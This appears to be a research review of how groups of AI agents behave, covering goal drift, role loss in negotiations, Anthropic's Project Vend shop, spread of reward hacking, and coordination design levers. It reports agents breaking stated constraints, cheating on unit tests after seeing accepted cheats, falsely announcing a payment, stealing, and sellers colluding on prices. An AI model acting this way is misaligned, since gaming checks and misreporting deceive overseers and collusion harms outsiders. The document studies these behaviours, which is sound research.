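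Pressure can also come from the files that agents share. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and then placed comments in the code that argued against it. When the rule favoured efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth of 12 tasks. It hardly ever broke the opposite rule. The agents drifted mainly towards values that their training presumably favours, though Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

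Some of this may be good judgement. According to one comment, auditors had found raw personal data in the output and the company risked large fines. A careful programmer might also stop after reading it. But anyone who can edit the code can write such a comment. The agents also met more of these comments as they worked, so it's hard to separate the effect of a longer run from the effect of more pressure.

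An agent needs to know its limits as well as its goal. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents doing a small firm's work, agents broke the rules in 2 of 15 runs when their instructions stated the constraints, and in 13 when they didn't. In every run under pressure, agents searched for information they shouldn't have used, but they acted on it in only about one in seven. Checking only their actions would therefore miss an agent that had collected several hundred ineligible contacts but not yet written to them.

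### Agents that forget whose side they are on

An agent with an assigned goal can also drift by taking on the role of the agent it is talking to. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or business supplies. Each agent had private instructions to maximise its own score. In some conversations, one agent, more often the customer, began to talk as if it had the other's job. One hotel customer proposed a package as if it were a hotel employee, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

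Agents lost their assigned role in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, typically starting around the eighth turn. Step-by-step reasoning hardly helped. Models that used it lost their role 32.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't. Yet 93% of all conversations ended in a deal. The researchers looked for role loss only in those conversations, so anyone who judged the agents by completed deals would have missed every case they found.

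All of these agents had a goal, so the study shows that a goal doesn't prevent role loss, but not whether it makes role loss less likely. Opposed goals could make it more likely. When the researchers replaced the negotiation with a medical consultation, in which the agents' goals didn't compete, most models kept their roles and the highest rate of role loss was 30%. However, this could also be because doctors and patients have more distinct roles than buyers and sellers.

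*SPASM* (2026) suggests how training could cause the confusion. Developers train models to be assistants, so a model playing a client tends to slip back into giving advice. Its partner then reads the slip, and each agent's mistakes encourage the other's. This fits the finding that customers lose their role more often than sellers, whose job is closer to an assistant's. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes another possible cause. As a conversation grows, the original instructions make up less of the context and may have less influence. The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds.

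Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced the rate at which agents lost their roles to about 9% by making them state their role in every message. That figure covers only GPT and Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost its role most often, could not use the required format, so comparing the 9% with 70% overstates the improvement.

Sometimes a software fault causes the change in behaviour. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), an agent's scaffold failed to reload its set-up, and the agent responded to a greeting as if "Paul", its persona, were somebody else. The conversation still represented Paul, but the agent had lost the part of the scaffold that normally helps tie the persona to its own role. A reader of the transcript could easily mistake this for gradual drift.

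### A shop with sales targets

The agents in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had a clear goal and worked for months, so they had time to drift from it. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office, lost money, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models and gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash could set objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a shared channel.

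After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Claudius could ask Cash to approve lenient treatment for a customer, and Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests while approving about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Much of the generosity seems to have moved from discounts to refunds, which cost the shop the whole sale instead of part of it.

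Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so it had much the same weakness. The sales targets gave the agents a reason to refuse customers, but the agents were still biased towards pleasing them.

The targets also didn't keep the agents' conversations on business. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night and had ended up on "eternal transcendence". The goal still came up in these exchanges, and one message celebrated reaching $527 in sales along with an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". The agents had made the target part of the escalation, each congratulating the other on ever greater achievements. The drift model excludes this case by assuming that a task adds no bias.

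The model's assumption that the target pulls constantly on the agents fails here too. At night there were presumably few customers to serve, so the agents had little work to do towards the target, but they could talk to someone through the reporting channel.

Other changes helped more than the manager, Cash, did. Anthropic had Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer, which made its quotes higher but more realistic. A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise so Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. Firmer prompts eventually reduced the unwise discounts and the late-night conversations. The shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash.

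It's hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many at once, including two model upgrades, and the staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Running two shops with the same model and procedures, but giving targets to only one, would show what the targets did.

### How a passing mark spreads cheating

A goal can also give agents a reason to behave badly. Anthropic's agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another because each was trying to finish its own job. It is harder to establish whether bad behaviour spreads by example. In Emergence World, the neighbours who might have taught an agent to break rules had also provoked it, so the agent may have been reacting to them rather than copying them.

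In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) avoided this problem by planting the bad example in most experiments. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test accepted only a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions banned code written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could follow the instructions and fail a test, or cheat by making its program return the wrong answer. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and about four-fifths of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

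Only 7% of Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These team figures may overstate the effect, because an agent was more likely to see a cheat if its problem was an easy one to cheat on. A controlled comparison, in which Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, gives a better estimate:

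| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate is far above its rate when working alone, probably because of one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents who couldn't see anyone else's work, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Telling agents what counted as success therefore led to a good deal of cheating before any agent had set an example.

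Agents also cheated after seeing a cheat attributed to themselves rather than to a teammate. All 84 agents cheated when they saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and 72 of 84 did when the record presented the same cheat as their own earlier attempt. The cheat probably influenced them mostly by showing them a way to pass, which could also explain why rejecting it was only partly effective. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated.

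Not every model cheated when an accepted cheat was visible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks.

Agents that cheated on one task could remain more likely to cheat on the next. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Most of the drift therefore depended on the conversation history and did not carry over through the notes.

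Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one programming problem, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far a cheat spreads depends heavily on the task. Seeing honest neighbours fail can also lead agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, and none cheated with an empty record.

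Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings that named the faulty test and the rule. In the networks, these warnings kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In smaller teams, the effect depended on when the warning came. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted.

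## Which design choices change how a group of agents behaves?

In Vaid's networks, posted warnings cut cheating by more than half with no change to the models or the task. Besides the goal, a designer can set the agents' roles, memory, and communication channels, the mix of models, the size of the group, what each prompt includes about the other agents, and which actions the software blocks.

### Telling agents about their partners

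In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to work together without agreeing on anything beforehand. In their main game, Cat & Dog, a player called Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, tries to guess which. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and collect 1 point. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Bob can decline to guess and collect half a point.

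A pair that had agreed on "light means cat" would earn 10 every time, but "light means dog" would work just as well. If Bob guesses, and reads the signal as Alice meant it with probability $q$, the pair can expect

$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

Removing the wall guarantees $10 - 5 = 5$, so signalling is better only if $q$ is above 0.75.

Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro treated a light as the conventional signal for the first option, cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as a warning of a dog. Playing Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall. Newer models aren't reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

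The researchers then told each agent that its partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of these trials, down from about 75%, and turned the light on in the rest. Knowing that its partner is a copy should help a model that has a settled idea of the natural signal, because the copy would have the same idea, but it made GPT-5.2 more willing to rely on a convention that it didn't consistently follow.

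### Labels as clues

Language-model agents read a description of their environment, and its wording can help them make the same choice. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to play a small card game in which the first player held card 1 or card 2 and could signal which by choosing action A or C. Both ways of matching cards to actions scored equally well, but nearly all the programs matched 1 with A and 2 with C, so they almost always succeeded together. Older learning algorithms can't use the order of the labels, and end up with a safe action that scores 8 instead of 10.

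In another version of the game, only the reverse matching guaranteed the full 10 points. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet, and scores fell. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German, so two agents reading translations of the same page could sort the animals differently.

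A conspicuous label can also keep agents from coordinating. When one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another had a big red arrow, the agents would have succeeded by all choosing either one. But Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

### Principles agreed in advance

Developers who can't agree on a signal for every situation could still agree on a general principle and put it in all their agents' prompts. Hayler and colleagues, for example, told agents to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention or on a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. Given this principle, agents running on different models consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog.

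The table shows results for pairs of copies. In the ten-round game, the players could build up a signal over time. In the bridge game, two agents had to cross a bridge that collapsed if both stayed on it too long.

| Game | Model | Failures, without and with the principle | Average score, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | 53%, 0% | −0.75, 5.00 |
| Cat & Dog | GPT-5.2 | 9%, 0% | 4.50, 5.00 |
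| Ten-round signalling | Grok 4.1 Fast | 4%, 0% | 95.8, 50.0 |
| Ten-round signalling | GPT-5.2 | 16%, 0% | 82.7, 50.0 |
| Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | 14%, 30% | −149.7, −15.9 |
| Bridge | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 10% | −13.0, −13.7 |

The principle reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. Without the principle, most pairs in the ten-round game established a signal and earned close to the maximum of 100. With it, they gave up points for certainty in every round and lost 40% to 48% of their score. The failure rate doesn't reflect this loss because these results still count as no failures under the researchers' threshold. On the bridge, Grok's agents stopped causing collapses but often waited for each other to go first.

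The principle therefore works better for agents that meet only once than for agents with time to learn each other's habits. It also helped agents that wrote programs very little. A language model later evolved a shorter principle that favours actions that make sense under several interpretations of a situation. Grok did better with this principle than with the handwritten one.

### Conflicts with a best answer

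Agents can agree more easily when one option is better for everyone. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, placed two to six simulated robots on a 20-by-20 grid with as many destinations as robots. Each robot ran its own copy of the same model. The robots ranked the destinations and exchanged their rankings once. When several wanted the same destination, each privately named the robot that should have it, knowing all the distances. They went ahead if they all named the same robot. Otherwise they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, the software chose at random.

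Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from destination G and 5 from H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The team finishes in 8 steps if robot 1 takes G and robot 2 takes H, but in 5 if they swap. Both robots should therefore name robot 2 to take G, although robot 1 is closer to it. An earlier method always gave the disputed destination to the lowest-numbered robot, so the team would have needed 8 steps.

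| Model | Agreed on first attempt | Average steps, lowest number wins | Average steps, robots choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

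The best possible average was 13.17 steps. Letting the robots choose helped with every model, and the number of unfinished trials fell from 37 to 9 out of 3,500. With five of the seven models, the robots agreed on a winner in more than 90% of conflicts. Robots naming a winner at random would have agreed about 43% of the time, since most conflicts involved only two robots. Agreement didn't guarantee a fast team, since Qwen's robots agreed almost as often as Gemma's but ranked destinations badly, which caused more than twice as many conflicts.

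The lowest-number rule is a weak comparison because it ignores distance. A few lines of code could pick the winner that lets the team finish soonest and break ties by number. Every robot running that code would agree every time, without a language model. The high agreement also comes from copies of one model reading almost identical prompts at temperature 0, so it may not carry over to robots from different developers.

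These prompts also told the agents that the others were identical models, as the harmful sentence in Cat & Dog did. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test what happens without that information, but when a conflict has a clearly best answer, copies can agree on that answer instead of relying on a guess about each other.

### Personas and thinking about others

Some tasks require agents to behave differently from one another. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, trying to make their guesses add up to a hidden target. Each agent saw only its own guesses and whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 93 and all ten guess 9, the total is 90. If all ten then guess 10, the total is 100. They can alternate between the two forever, whereas seven guesses of 9 and three of 10 would reach the target.

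Riedl compared three prompts. The first contained only the game's instructions. The second added a persona, such as a quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third added both a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

To test whether a group was more than a collection of individuals, Riedl used mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, adjusted for the target, one of the tests is

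$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive $S$ means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. This is a sign of synergy, which is information found only in the combination of guesses. Suppose the next total is too high if exactly one of two agents has guessed high, and not otherwise. If each agent independently guesses high half the time, an observer learns nothing about whether the next total will be too high from one guess, but can work it out from both. If the agents always guess alike, the observer learns as much from either guess as from both, which is redundancy.

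With GPT-4.1 and 200 groups per prompt, the third prompt made groups more predictable. The guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error only under this prompt, and even then the third agent's guesses added nothing to those of the best pair. Riedl interprets this as agents aligning with the feedback they all receive. The evidence that the prompt also increased synergy is weaker. A test on pairs of agents found significant synergy in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt. A stricter analysis favoured the third prompt, but a different correction for trends over time reversed that result.

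The prompts didn't significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did ($p = 0.014$). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) concludes that performance improves only when both are present. That conclusion is too strong, because a statistical association in one game doesn't show that increasing both would make a group succeed.

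Personas raised the success rates of some other models, from 60% to 75% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 51% to 71% for Qwen3. Adding the instruction to think about others then lowered these rates to 71% and 58%, respectively. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning about what the others might be thinking, so Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

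The choice of personas didn't matter, so having personas may have helped just by making copies of one model less alike. The third prompt also told agents to complement the group's guesses, which is part of the solution. No group received that instruction without personas, so the experiment can't measure its separate effect.

### A memory that decays

Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, studied groups without an assigned task. Three agents shared a text store and could message one another, but remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. Their instructions were "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!" and, with a cycle number, "Continue your work." Text in the store and inboxes decayed. For an item that was $a$ cycles old, the chance of corruption for its letters and digits was

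$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(a-10)}}$$

This is about 3% after three cycles and 50% after ten. After about sixteen cycles it passes 95%, and the software deleted the item.

Jones and Hauert ran ten groups for 100 cycles each. Each group wrote as much text as a novel contains, and many invented names stayed in use long after the original text had disappeared. The agents preserved ideas by reading recent text and writing it out again. Jones and Hauert describe this as culture in the sense used by the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who argues that ideas last because people keep reconstructing them.

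The groups handled the decay in three ways. Four groups kept adding to a few long entries, so 38% to 52% of the stored text they read was corrupted. Another four wrote new entries each cycle and read the latest ones, which reduced that share to between 5% and 18%. The remaining two put many of their ideas into entry names, which didn't decay. One of them created 1,690 different names and never read much of the text stored under them.

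Jones and Hauert saw all three approaches in both mixes of models they tried, so neither the mix nor the store determined which one a group adopted. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether decay caused the culture, because they ran no groups with a permanent store. Without decay, names might last just as long with less rewriting.

The wording of the instructions probably mattered a great deal. Jones and Hauert report that agents described only as curious and creative tended to check their messages, find nothing and stop. The instruction "Explore and play!" kept them active, while "Research create play!" tended to lead them into managing projects and writing imitation academic papers. OpenLife's agents also became more active after a prompt change.

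For agents with separate tasks, Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating any shared store as a communication channel, with a separate section for each agent and a log of its use.

### Channels, models and numbers

A communication channel changes little if agents ignore it. In Jones and Hauert's groups, Claude and Kimi usually checked their messages, but Gemini checked only about a quarter of the time. Agents that do use a channel may use it against outsiders, as Anthropic's seller agents did when they fixed prices in private.

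Mixing models makes it less likely that every agent chooses the same flawed plan, but a mixed group may lack shared assumptions. In the game Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with copies of itself because it always used the same signal, but it coordinated poorly with models that read the signal differently. Agents that share a model can still fail to coordinate, as pairs of Grok agents did in 53% of their games.

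Larger groups did worse when their contributions had to fit together. In 7,150 preliminary runs of the guessing game, Riedl found that each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for a group of fifteen would be roughly 37% of those for a group of three. A higher temperature improved the odds, presumably because it made identical agents guess differently. When Anthropic increased its game-building groups from 10 agents to 80, the groups also merged a smaller share of their changes, and the drop was steep with the older models.

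### Written rules and enforced limits

A designer can forbid an action in words or have the software block it. In Emergence World's mixed town, stealing was described as a criminal act in the theft tool's description. But when Kade used the tool on Flora, the software checked that Flora was close enough and then transferred the credits. The written ban could have prevented the theft only if Kade had obeyed it.

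In the same town, Genome tried to pay another agent one credit but didn't have enough. The payment tool required a sufficient balance, so it blocked the transfer regardless of what Genome believed or argued. This protected the ledger, but it didn't stop Genome from falsely announcing two seconds later that it had sent the credit.

Akkil and colleagues recommend preconditions for tool use, such as a signed authorisation before a tool runs. They cite a proof that, if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some adversarial prompt can bring it out, so training alone can't guarantee that an agent will obey a ban. But they didn't compare towns with and without the theft tool. Agents that couldn't steal might have traded more, or begged and lied more.

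Penalties are stronger than a written ban but weaker than blocking an action, and in Garra's pricing experiment they worked better than a warning. *Institutional AI* sets out a comparison of profit-seeking agents under no rules, under a written ban on collusion, and under a monitor that penalises violations. The monitored agents also receive a notice each round with their current status and advice on how to recover from a penalty. Adding a group that received notices without penalties would show whether the notices or the penalties mattered.

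### The levers compared

Researchers have tested most of these design choices only on agents with an assigned goal. A prompt that makes strangers cautious in a scored game might have no effect in an open-ended chat, where no choice is safe or risky. In the table, "only" marks a design choice with evidence from one kind of setting. Different models often behave very differently under the same conditions, which suggests that the model matters at least as much as the design choice. The last column notes where this is a problem.

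| Lever | Setting | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating that the partner is a copy | Goal only | GPT-5.2 took the safe option in about 5% of trials, down from 75% | Good for one game; the size of the effect varies by model |
| Shared coordination principle | Goal only | Fewer failures in 6 of 9 games for Grok and 5 of 9 for GPT-5.2 | Good for two models; lower scores in repeated games |
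| Robots name a winner | Goal only | Teams finished 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner | Good against a weak rule; agreement depends heavily on the model |
| Personas | Goal | Success up 15 points with Gemini and 20 with Qwen3 | Moderate; no significant change with GPT-4.1 |
| Personality files on Moltbook | No goal | Average post length from 9 to 261 words | Weak; one agent per file |
| Instruction to think about others | Goal only | More predictable groups, no clear gain in success | Moderate; always combined with personas |
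| Prescribed teams or a chief executive | Goal only | Little difference to the games | Moderate; one developer's models |
| Encouragement to explore | No goal only | Agents stayed active | Weak; mostly informal trials |
| Reminder to check the store again | Goal only | Cross-agent reading in 50 of 50 trials with it, 1 of 50 without | Strong for GPT-6 Astra; repeated in a second version |
| Shared or private store | Goal only | Joint success in 49 and 47 of 50 trials, against none | Strong, but the task made it almost inevitable |
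| Decaying store | No goal only | Names outlasted the text that introduced them | Weak; no permanent store for comparison |
| Private channel between sellers | Goal only | Explicit price agreements by the third round | Moderate; one developer's models |
| Mixed models | Both | Clashing signals in Cat & Dog; fewer violations by Grok agents in a mixed town | Good for the game, weak for the town |
| Larger groups | Goal only | Odds of success down about 8% per extra agent | Strong for GPT-4.1 in one game |
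| Checking prices before quoting | Goal only | More realistic quotes in Project Vend | Weak; many changes at once |
| Written bans | Roles, no common goal | No crimes in the Claude town, 683 in the Gemini town | The difference comes from the models; no town lacked the bans |
| Software preconditions | Roles, no common goal only | Blocked calls that failed the check | Certain for the blocked action; effect on other behaviour untested |
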